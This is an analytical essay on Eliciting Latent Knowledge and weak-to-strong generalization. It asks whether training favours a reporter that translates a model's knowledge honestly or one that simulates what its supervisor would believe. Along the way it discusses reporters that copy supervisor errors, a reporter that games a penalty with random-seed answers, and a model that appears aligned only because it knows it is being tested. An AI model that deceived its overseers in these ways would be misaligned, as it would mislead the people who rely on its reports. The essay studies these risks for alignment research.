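The impossibility result also covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour. A strategy that looked inside the model might tell the two agents apart. ARC had similarly suspected in its contest rules that better data alone wouldn't solve ELK and that the training objective would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make progress using behaviour alone. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, then aims to elicit the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator in deployment. The varied oversight encourages the model to represent the difference between good and poor verdicts. But nobody can supply an ideal evaluator's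 labels on the questions that matter most, so the developer still relies on generalization.

The assumption of optimal agents explains why Theorem 5.1 doesn't conflict with the weak-to-strong results, in which students copied some of their supervisors' errors and not others. A weak model's answer is a fixed function of the question, so a student with unlimited capacity and data could in principle learn to predict its errors. Real students get a limited amount of fine-tuning. Whenever a student answers correctly where its supervisor is predictably wrong, it loses reward, so it isn't optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Other errors look random to the student, and on those the honest answer is the optimal one anyway. (The confidence loss described earlier falls outside the theorem for another reason, since it partly rewards the student for agreeing with itself.)

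The theorem requires exact optimality, but when learnable errors are rare, an agent can be honest and still come close to the optimum. Suppose the overflow bugs appear in 2% of the engineer's snippets. Being honest about them lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 each time, or 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 per snippet on average, so an agent could be honest about everything and still score within one percentage point of the best possible. When learnable errors are common, as they may be with a very weak supervisor, honesty lowers the reward far more. Pessimists can still take the theorem as describing the direction in which training pushes, because the closer a model gets to the optimum, the less often it can be right where its supervisor is predictably wrong.

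Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. If anything, this assumption makes the problem easier, because without it the agent's model of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to the question, and then it wouldn't be clear what an honest answer was. All the counterexamples ARC listed for its contest involve a predictor whose concepts differ from ours, but the simulator is possible even in the code-review case, where the agent and the engineer mean the same thing by "correct".

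Theorem 5.1 covers only settings in which the agent's answer can't affect its reward by changing the world. This restriction matters more for the SmartVault than for code review, because the SmartVault reporter's answers are supposed to help decide which plan the system carries out. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the SmartVault. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need this restriction.

### How far good results should move a probability

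Neither theorem says how likely the simulator is, and a developer deciding whether to trust a model needs some estimate of that. Suppose training favours the direct translator in today's models, and the question is whether this preference will *flip*, so that training favours the human simulator in much more capable ones. Before looking at any experiments, someone thinks a flip is 50% likely. Then the benign results come in. By Bayes' theorem,

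P(flip | benign) = P(flip) · P(benign | flip) / [P(flip) · P(benign | flip) + P(no flip) · P(benign | no flip)]

The effect of benign results on the probability of a later flip depends on how likely those results would be today if a flip were coming. The flip might happen only at abilities well beyond those of current models, in which case current models would look much the same either way. Suppose the probability of a flip starts at 50%, and benign results are 90% likely if there will be a flip and 95% likely if there won't. Benign results then lower the probability only slightly, to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49%.

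Now suppose today's experiments would probably show signs of a coming flip, such as larger models getting steadily worse at disagreeing with their supervisors. Benign results might then be 20% likely if there will be a flip and 90% likely if there won't. The same results would now lower the probability of a flip to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%, which is very reassuring.

People also start from different priors:

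| Chance of a flip before the results | Afterwards, if benign results were 90% and 95% likely | Afterwards, if benign results were 20% and 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 66.7% |

With the 90% and 95% figures, people who disagreed before the experiments will reasonably disagree almost as much afterwards.

On those figures, a failure should change someone's estimate more than a success would. A bad result would be 10% likely if a flip is coming and 5% likely if not, so seeing one would double the odds of a flip and raise a 50% estimate to 67%. A pessimist with those likelihoods should therefore take failures seriously and give successes little weight, though this may look biased.

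The benign results we have add up to less than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Ten independent results, each 90% likely if a flip will eventually occur and 95% likely if it won't, would lower the probability of a flip from 50% to about 37%. But if a flip needs more ability than any current model has, that one fact explains all ten successes, and the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Testing more datasets on similar models doesn't fix this. Testing models across a wide range of capabilities might, if the mechanism behind a flip strengthens gradually.

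*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the group's work, uses a mathematical example to show how much depends on whether observed cases resemble unobserved ones. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If you check 1,000 of the numbers and 520 of them score +1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of (520 − 480) / 1,000 = 0.04. But if you have reason to think that the scores balance out and that one number's score is no evidence about another's, your best guess for the unchecked numbers is an average of zero, so only the checked scores contribute. Your estimate is then 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

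The ARC researcher aims to avoid assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour people have seen. That would be too strict a rule for forecasting the next generation of models, which share most of their methods and much of their data with old ones. Christiano extrapolated in one respect in 2021, when he wrote that if current models could do a task, future models probably could too. This inference is safe for abilities but less safe for the choice of reporter, because simulating a supervisor is also an ability, and better models should be better at it.

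A model may also know it is being tested. Christiano says that current AI systems are fully aware of this, and that a system that wanted people to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned. Such a system would almost certainly produce benign results whatever it planned to do later, so those results would not be evidence of its honesty. This is an unlikely explanation for the weak-to-strong results, at least for small pretrained models with a little fine-tuning, but the problem gets more serious as the models being tested become more capable.

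### Whether the worst case asks too much

Optimists can accept all this and reply that people run power stations and airlines without a proof that covers every conceivable failure. Real training has biases, and if those biases favour honesty strongly enough, it doesn't matter in practice that a bad reporter exists among the possible models.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, defends part of this reply in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). If an unaligned AI is searching for ways past your checks, blocking some of them achieves little, because it will use the others. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, doesn't search for ways past your checks. If half the models it might find are aligned, you have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common bad models are, and can't be inferred from the fact that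 some exist.

For ELK, this means that optimists are right to treat the reporter's training as a matter of probabilities. Using the reporter is different, because the vault's search selects plans that score well. Suppose the reporter wrongly says that the diamond is safe on one plan in 100,000, and that these plans score highest because their videos look perfect. A search through a million plans would find about ten of them and choose one, while a test on 3,000 ordinary plans would have only about a 3% chance of including any. High average accuracy on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reporter will withstand a search, even if the benign generalization is real.

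Shlegeris also gives a reason for worst-case assumptions that doesn't involve predicting failure. Cryptographers design systems as though an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. A system that is secure under this assumption is also secure in easier conditions, and if no system can meet it, they learn they need some other protection. Someone who works on worst-case ELK for this reason can agree that the counterexamples are far-fetched, but can't then cite them as evidence that future models will probably lie.

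ARC acknowledges on its website that this approach may overlook methods that work for reasons specific to real networks. Benign generalization could be one such reason. If pretrained networks happen to represent the truth in a form that fine-tuning easily picks up, a method that relies on this could work well for years and still fail on the first counterexample in the builder-breaker game.

The search for a worst-case solution may also fail. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one exists for ELK, and he thought it about as likely that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. When people objected that his failure stories involved unrealistic models, he answered that real models will probably use some similar reasoning, along with much else, and that he had seen no alignment scheme that worked *because* a model was messy. A bigger, messier model is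 more likely to have some parts that are easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. I find this a persuasive reason to study simple cases, though it doesn't show that the particular failures in them will occur.

ARC has in practice accepted some limits on what the worst case includes. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, no method of reading the finished network would work in the worst case. ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording its structure as it forms. This approach aims to cover only networks whose training someone could observe, not arbitrary weights.

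The original ELK report describes two hopes that Christiano and colleagues thought lay behind most optimism about alignment. The first, mentioned earlier, is that ELK will be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, whether through training on confident answers or through another method, such as reading a model's internals. The second is that ELK will eventually become a problem, but that until then people can get by with weaker systems, training them on tasks that break down into pieces a person can check and using them to help find a lasting solution. They had met nobody who expected ELK to remain a real problem and didn't mind. Not minding would mean trusting AI systems to build a factory in Tanzania without knowing whether it was making drones to kill everyone.

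Today's results support the hope of getting by with weaker systems much more than they support the hope that ELK is easy at any level of intelligence, which is close to being a worst-case claim itself. Getting by with weaker systems requires benign generalization to last for perhaps another generation or two of models.

Getting by also requires that the weaker systems help enough, and soon enough. Christiano expects that if existing methods broke down, any delay people arranged would probably last months or years, not decades. People would spend much of that time on immediate threats, and AI systems might still be producing conceptual research that only looked good. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. So even he thinks they will probably work until then, although he warns that developers could still apply them badly.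 Given those odds, it makes sense to use the methods that work now and also pay some people to look for a replacement.

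## Why the easier way of answering could change as models grow

When two reporters fit the training data equally well, training tends to produce whichever is easier to learn. Today that often seems to be the truthful one. That would reverse if translating the predictor's latent knowledge got harder as predictors grew, while simulating a human's answers stayed about as hard.

ARC's report reached this possibility indirectly. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a penalty that would make the human simulator score worse than the direct translator, so that training would minimise

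(error on the labelled questions) + *λ* · (penalty on the reporter)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With clean labels the first term is the same for both reporters, so the penalty decides between them.

### Short reporters and fast reporters

The first candidate was complexity, roughly how much information it takes to specify the reporter. Complexity seems to favour the translator. A simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. A translator needs only a dictionary that gives each human concept's counterpart in the predictor. Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The dictionary would then need very few entries, but the simulator would still need most of the human model.

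The length of an entry depends on the predictor. "There are two people in the room" is easy to look up in a predictor that represents solid objects, harder in one that represents molecules, and harder still in one that represents atoms or fields. This doesn't affect the simulator, which reasons about the predicted video as a person would. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example isn't realistic and that the physical world has a limited number of layers, but they think other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect.

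ARC gives a more precise example using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects, such as one kind that stays still and another that drifts diagonally. To say whether a drifting object is at some location, the translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells, whose description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which ARC assumes grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the translator is both longer and slower than the simulator. The predictor's own rules are very short here, so the translator's extra length and running time come from the difference between the predictor's variables and the human ones, and that difference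 needn't grow with the predictor's size.

A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because the simulator has to reason through the human's model even to answer one question, while the translator might just look the answer up. But a very large predictor causes problems here too. If it has ten trillion variables, the translator could have to read and combine many of them to answer almost any question.

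However, the translator can reuse the predictor's work. Most of the computation in reasoning with a Bayes net goes into inference, the search for whatever best explains the observations. In the example of the camera with a hundred possible software flaws, a simulator of a diligent person has to check the video for signs of every flaw. The predictor has already identified the flaw the attacker used in order to predict the video, and the translator can read off the result. A more capable predictor solves harder inference problems, so reusing its work saves more computation. Christiano and colleagues thought this might give the translator an "enduring benefit".

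The benefit depends on the training questions requiring difficult inference. Some inference is practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the translator would fail at that too. A trainer would need questions that are hard for anyone reasoning from the video, easy given the predictor's latent knowledge, and still possible for someone to label correctly. ARC couldn't rule out such a dataset and left its existence as an open problem.

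A refinement also penalizes the reporter for the predictor's computation it relies on. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to have computed the rip, because that is when a viewer would find out.

Sometimes the order is reversed. A careful thief might rig the camera so that nobody will ever notice anything, and only then decide whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter would be faster than the honest one, but wrong if the thief steals the diamond.

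### Rewarding answers that depend on the world

Other penalties are based on what a reporter's answers depend on. For example, one could penalise reporters that work with many predictors, since a simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video, while a translator works only with the one it was built for. But a simulator could avoid this penalty by quickly checking the predictor's internals and giving nonsense answers if they were unfamiliar.

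The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This could favor the translator because, when a theft leaves no trace on the video, only the translator answers differently than it would if there had been no theft.

A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person watching a quiet night would put the chance of hidden tampering at 1%. The reporter can use an arbitrary feature of the predictor's activations to choose about 1% of such nights and report tampering on those. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state but are unrelated to whether tampering happened. This takes only slightly more computation than simulating the person, so if simulation takes much less computation than translation, the random-seed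 reporter does too.

Giving the supervisor more evidence has a similar weakness. Developers could install extra cameras that the predictor doesn't have to predict, and show the footage to the people writing the labels. In a follow-up post, the Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could learn to predict that footage too and then simulate someone who had seen all of it, perhaps with little extra computation. The post claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

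### What the predictor already contains

A reporter can use whatever the predictor has learned, so training only has to add what the predictor lacks. This matters a great deal for simulation, because predicting human writing or scenes with people in them requires a good model of what people notice and believe. A simulator could feed the predicted video into that existing model and report what a person would conclude. ARC thought this kind of sharing was almost inevitable if developers trained the predictor and reporter together.

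Suppose, using invented numbers, that translation has 10 units of difficulty for each predictor variable the translator has to read. Simulation has 10,000 units if training has to build a model of the supervisor from scratch, but only 500 if the predictor already models people. Translation is then easier below 1,000 variables in the first case, but only below 50 in the second.

| Variables read | Cost of translation | Cheaper if simulation costs 10,000 | Cheaper if simulation costs 500 |
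|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | Translation | Translation |
| 50 | 500 | Translation | Equal |
| 200 | 2,000 | Translation | Simulation |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | Equal | Simulation |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | Simulation | Simulation |

ARC didn't make this sharing its central counterexample, because with a large enough predictor the simulator can be the easier way to answer even if it has to learn about people by itself. Whether the flip comes at 50 variables or 1,000 makes no difference to a worst-case argument, but it could matter more than anything else in the table for a forecast about the next few generations of models.

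The first column gives the number of variables the translator must read to answer a question, not the number in the predictor. If a predictor grew a thousandfold but kept one compact feature for the diamond's location, translation would still take little computation, and the easier way of answering would not change. Whether capable models keep such features is an empirical question.

The other numbers can change too. Writers often describe the world correctly, so a model trained on their text has had a lot of practice at putting what it represents into words. If this reduced translation to 1 unit per variable, the easier way of answering would switch at 10,000 and 500 variables instead. Pretraining makes both ways of answering easier, and the result depends on which one it helps more. Experiments that train models to copy a supervisor's errors give some idea of how much it helps simulation.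 Better supervision could also make simulation harder, because the conclusions of a person with AI assistants are harder to reproduce. The Alignment Research Center allows that simulating the best possible supervision might be too slow or complex to be a threat, or might give the right answers.

Counting only the extra units each change requires also supports a hopeful plan from the contest, which was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough that translation is easier than simulation, and each later reporter would need only a small update. In the illustrative model, if each new predictor adds 20 variables, updating the translator takes 200 units while switching to simulation takes 500. The reporter therefore stays honest even when translating from scratch would take far more units than simulation. According to the Alignment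 Research Center, many machine-learning researchers already have a similar hope, that a system made honest early in training will stay honest because each update is small.

In its counterexample, a predictor acquires a second, quite different way of predicting the world, as if one that had reasoned about objects in the Game of Life began to reason about cells as well. The predictor can give the new method very little weight at first and increase it smoothly, but the reporter needs a whole new dictionary from the start to translate from it. If that means reading 5,000 variables, the update requires 50,000 units, compared with 500 for a simulator. The reporter would then probably translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest. It would look honest in tests that drew mostly on the older kind of knowledge.

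### What gradient descent favours

Description length and running time are only stand-ins for what gradient descent favours, and developers would have to add ARC's penalties on them deliberately. Ordinary training includes a loose version of the penalty on description length, since weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero, tends to discourage complicated solutions, but it usually includes nothing similar for running time. A standard network does the same amount of computation on an input whichever method it has learned, so a faster method has no advantage unless the slower one needs more steps than the network has layers.

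The evidence for a preference for simplicity is fairly good. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work showing that even networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, though the bias weakens in some "chaotic" settings. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether costs that cross can predict when a network changes its method. They score a solution by

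total cost = *L* + *N* · *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Training should favour the solution with the lowest total.

Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour or a watermark could also reveal the answer. They estimated *L* from the excess error a network accumulated while learning to use one clue alone. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted networks would switch clues had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which they did. The networks switched gradually, using both clues for a while.

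With clean labels, *D* is the same for both reporters, so the choice depends only on *L*. Learnable errors increase *D* for the translator. If they add an average of 0.01 bits per label, and the translator takes 1,000 bits to describe and the simulator 10,000, then the simulator has the lower total after 9,000 / 0.01 = 900,000 labels. This is the earlier trade-off between a fixed bias and a growing number of wrong labels, in a form that Marty and colleagues have tested on a small image task.

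One of their experiments followed this pattern. The watermarks predicted the training labels better than the digit's shape did, but took more data to learn. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which stop working when their relationship to the labels changes.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) found similar reversals in networks that memorise their training data and only much later learn the general rule. They argue that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows while the general rule doesn't, so training favours the general rule once the dataset passes a critical size. They also produced the opposite change, making a network go from perfect to low accuracy on new cases.

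*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on mixtures of simple tasks. A trade-off between each strategy's error and its complexity almost perfectly predicted the models' outputs throughout training. Under some conditions, models first learned a strategy that worked on new tasks, then switched to one that fitted only the tasks they had seen. So a model can lose a good strategy as training continues, although none of these experiments involved a model simulating its supervisor.

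There is also theoretical support for counting only the extra cost. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simple kind of linear network. In one setting, fine-tuning favours the solution with the smallest value of

Σᵢ (weight on feature *i* in fine-tuning)² / |weight on feature *i* from pretraining|

A feature that pretraining made ten times as strong therefore carries a tenth of the penalty when the model uses it. In other settings, pretraining doesn't change the penalty. The size of the network's starting weights determines which setting applies. Experiments on more realistic models, including image networks and small transformers, showed that these starting weights affect generalization there too.

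*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied how fine-tuning language models on narrowly harmful examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. A model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This fits the idea that what a model already contains shapes how it generalizes, though it doesn't show that models generalize in a particular way because it is easier.

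Description length is still an imperfect guide to what networks learn easily. Parity, the rule "answer yes if an odd number of these switches are on", takes one sentence to state, but *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) notes that networks have great difficulty learning it when there are many switches. The bias may favour functions that depend on only a few inputs at a time. That could make it harder to learn a translator that has to combine thousands of variables, even if the rule for combining them is short. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds that description length is hard to measure for neural networks, so nobody can simply compute it for the two reporters in a real model.

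The order of learning can also matter. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) finds that in a small one-layer model, which of the competing parts of the network prevails depends on how fast each one learns. Once one part explains the labels, little error remains to train the other. If reporters behave the same way, a translator that training found early could survive even after simulation became the easier way to answer. But some of the strategies that Wurgaft and colleagues observed didn't last, so a translator learned early may still be replaced.

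Experts have also guessed wrongly about which solution training will favour. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to predict that training on narrowly harmful data would make models behave badly in general. Models can learn just the narrow task, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect considerably more brittle than earlier work suggested. Models' apparent recovery after a few good examples was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. If response length can change a result that much, we can't yet predict from a general theory of difficulty when a real model would switch to a different way of answering.

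### Whether consistency could keep honesty cheaper

ARC wasn't sure that training must select against translation. Its most promising penalty compares a reporter's answers across inputs. If two nights are almost identical but tampering is obvious on only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only on that night is suspect.

A simulator can also leave subtler traces. Suppose a plan involves reading one memory location repeatedly. The predictor correctly gives this a 49% chance of corrupting the camera feed, but people who notice it think the chance is 1%. The predictor and these people all give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond will therefore look safe about half the time.

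Whenever things look safe, the simulator can explain this by tampering or by a successful defence. People would consider the two equally unlikely, and either one makes the other unnecessary. Over many nights, the simulator reports each about 25% of the time, but both together less than 1% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide on about 6% of nights. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for independent reports. A penalty on the strange negative correlation would affect only the simulator.

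An honest reporter's answers are consistent in this way automatically, because they all come from one model of the world. A dishonest reporter has to keep each answer consistent with what it would say about exponentially many inputs it hasn't seen. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, in which a weak verifier can check far more by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. They hoped that with enough such checks, honesty might be the way to pass that takes the least computation.

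Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that works out which correlations people would find suspicious and adjusts its answers to remove them. To do this, it needs to know in which direction people's beliefs are wrong. A model only slightly better than the human one might be enough to find this out, even though the task seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. If the human model has *N* variables and the predictor has a trillion times as many, a model with 2*N* variables could reveal the errors with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation needs. Christiano and colleagues called their argument that cheating would take little computation "very far from watertight", and thought some consistency check might well give translation a large advantage.

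The easiest strategy might not even have to be entirely honest. If translating were merely a useful step towards giving convincing answers, the best reporter would contain a translator, and developers could try to extract it. Christiano and colleagues thought this would deal with the hardest part of the problem. After working through the penalties, they no longer knew whether ELK had any fundamental difficulty or only technical ones.

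They also thought the messiness of real models might delay a failure. As a caricature, a method that works for a tidy Bayes net with up to a billion parameters might keep working on real systems until they had a trillion, because most of a real system's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

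## How hard it is for a model to copy its supervisor's errors

Whether honest answers stay easier to learn than the supervisor's errors depends partly on how hard the supervisor is to simulate. In most weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor was a small language model, and nothing in the student's pretraining had prepared it to imitate that model. The supervisors that ultimately matter are people, and pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write. If students failed to copy their supervisors only because small models make odd mistakes, the good results may not carry over to human supervisors.

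### Students copied fewer errors as they grew

With unlimited data, a student trained only to match weak labels should end up matching them perfectly, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Burns and colleagues saw students move in that direction even with limited data. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. Since these students hadn't yet seen any example twice, their accuracy fell because they were learning the supervisor's errors, not because of the ordinary overfitting that comes from repeated examples.

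Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Without them, the best a developer could do was stop when the student most closely matched the weak labels, which left PGR on the language tasks about 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment.

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that the student repeats, and *m* the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. On yes-or-no questions,

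student's accuracy = *wr* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)

agreement = *wr* + (1 − *w*)*m*

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student repeats 90% of its right answers and 60% of its mistakes. The student's accuracy is 54% + 16% = 70%, and its agreement with the supervisor is 54% + 24% = 78%. So a student can beat its supervisor by ten points while repeating most of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement is higher than accuracy whenever *m*, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats, is above one half. In a handful of the most successful runs with the confidence loss, which rewards a student for trusting its own answers, agreement fell below accuracy, so those students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' mistakes.

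Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This was surprising, because they had more capacity to learn those errors and the training objective rewarded them for it. Larger students could have lost accuracy during training and still repeated fewer errors, because they started with more right answers.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier research on training one network to reproduce another's outputs had found something similar. But a larger student also knows more of the correct answers, so it may have become more inclined to give them without finding the supervisor's errors any harder to copy. The agreement figures are consistent with both explanations. Larger students also didn't do better on every task, and in chess they recovered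 a smaller share of the performance gap when the supervisor stayed the same.

Making a supervisor harder to imitate doesn't automatically make the student more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students matched the supervisor less well but were no more accurate.

A student may also share a mistake with its supervisor without having copied it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. In the example above, chance alone would give 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% agreement, so the observed 78% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from weak-to-strong training on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. Goel and colleagues also found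 that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models get more capable. If developers use one strong model to supervise a slightly stronger one, the student may have many of its supervisor's errors before training starts.

### Tests in which copying was easy

Burns and colleagues warned that their experiments may overstate how well generalization will go, a concern they called *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human labels might just give human-level answers. The students in the experiments had no comparable preparation for imitating small models. Burns and colleagues conjectured that if two students were equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor would generalize worse.

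In the simplest of several tests, the supervisors and students were linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized model's internal representation of a set of science questions, which is a long list of numbers called features. Each supervisor could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. Students barely improved on their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

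Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as each supervisor. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. Students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor, so they had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

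These were linear classifiers, which may have a much weaker built-in bias toward the truth than a fine-tuned language model. But Burns and colleagues found similar differences when they fine-tuned whole models. They kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only which questions had them: the longest questions, the shortest, those a strong model was least sure about, those it got right most confidently, or a random selection. PGR varied widely across these conditions. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

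PGR therefore partly depends on the kinds of errors the supervisor makes. This affects how the results in earlier sections should be read. Human errors have their own patterns, so a student's score with a small model as supervisor may differ from the score it would get with human supervisors.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, with "correct" or "incorrect" matching the weak supervisor's label. The student could then imitate its supervisor just by repeating that word.

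| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Benign generalization almost disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied so much between tasks that its average of 0.046 is hard to tell from zero.

This test comes closer than any other to changing only the difficulty of simulation. The students had the same pretraining and the questions were otherwise unchanged, so the truth should have been about as easy to find as before. Simulation became almost effortless while translation stayed as hard as it was, and the students switched to simulation. This is strong evidence against the idea that pretrained models will report the truth however easy the alternative is. But repeating a word is far easier than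 working out what a person would conclude from a video, so the test doesn't show where human supervision falls between the two columns.

### The student's gain and its misfit

Theory gives a similar picture. Write E(*a*, *b*) for the average squared difference between the answers of *a* and *b*. For a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels, Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions,

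E(student, truth) ≤ E(supervisor, truth) − E(student, supervisor)

The last term is the *misfit*, or how far the student's answers remain from the labels it trained on. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22. If the misfit is zero, the student gives the same answers as the supervisor and is no more accurate.

For example, suppose a supervisor scores code from 0 to 1, and all the code is correct, so the right score is always 1. Half the programs are long, and the supervisor distrusts long programs, so it gives them 0.2 and gives short ones 0.8. Its mean squared error is (0.2² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.34.

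A student that can't use length has to give every program the same score. The score that best fits the labels is 0.5, which is 0.3 away from each of them, so the student's misfit is 0.3² = 0.09. Its error is 0.5² = 0.25, exactly the supervisor's 0.34 minus the misfit. A student that can use length will reproduce the 0.8 and the 0.2, so in this example the extra ability only raises its error, from 0.25 to 0.34.

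Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, set out the conditions and extended the result to other measures of error:

- The student must be able to express the truth. In their set-up, training changes only the final layer, so some setting of that layer has to give exactly the right answers.
- The functions available to the student must form a *convex* set, meaning that if it can express two functions, it can also express any weighted average of them.
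- Training must find a function that fits the weak labels about as well as any available one.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Training moves the student to the point in its set closest to the supervisor. The truth is also in the set, and because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

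The third condition matters when we use misfit to judge a real model. A student that answered at random would often disagree with its supervisor but would learn nothing. Under the theorem, disagreement counts in the student's favor only if it remains after the student has fitted the labels as well as it can.

Real fine-tuning doesn't satisfy all the inequality's conditions, because the functions that a whole network can express don't generally form a convex set. For classification, Mulgund and Pabbaraju also had to reverse the usual penalty, so that it measures the divergence of the student from the labels rather than of the labels from the student. With that change, and with students that averaged about 100 classifiers, the gains in their text and image experiments closely followed the misfit. For a standard fine-tuned language model, the inequality helps explain how gains can arise but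 doesn't guarantee them.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, followed a student model through training on a small image-like task. Some examples contain an easy clue, some a hard one and some both. The supervisor is a linear network that can only guess when an example has just the hard clue, while the student can in principle get everything right. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. If training continues until the student fits every label, its error rises to about the supervisor's level. This resembles the fall in accuracy in the reward-modelling experiments and suggests that some of today's benign results depend on stopping early.

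### What a much stronger student would do

A Bayesian argument leads to the same limit. EleutherAI explains the benign results by proposing that the student starts with a prior that favours the truth, and that limited training doesn't overturn it. But if the student's hypotheses include an exact model of the supervisor, enough labels will favour that model, however improbable it was at first.

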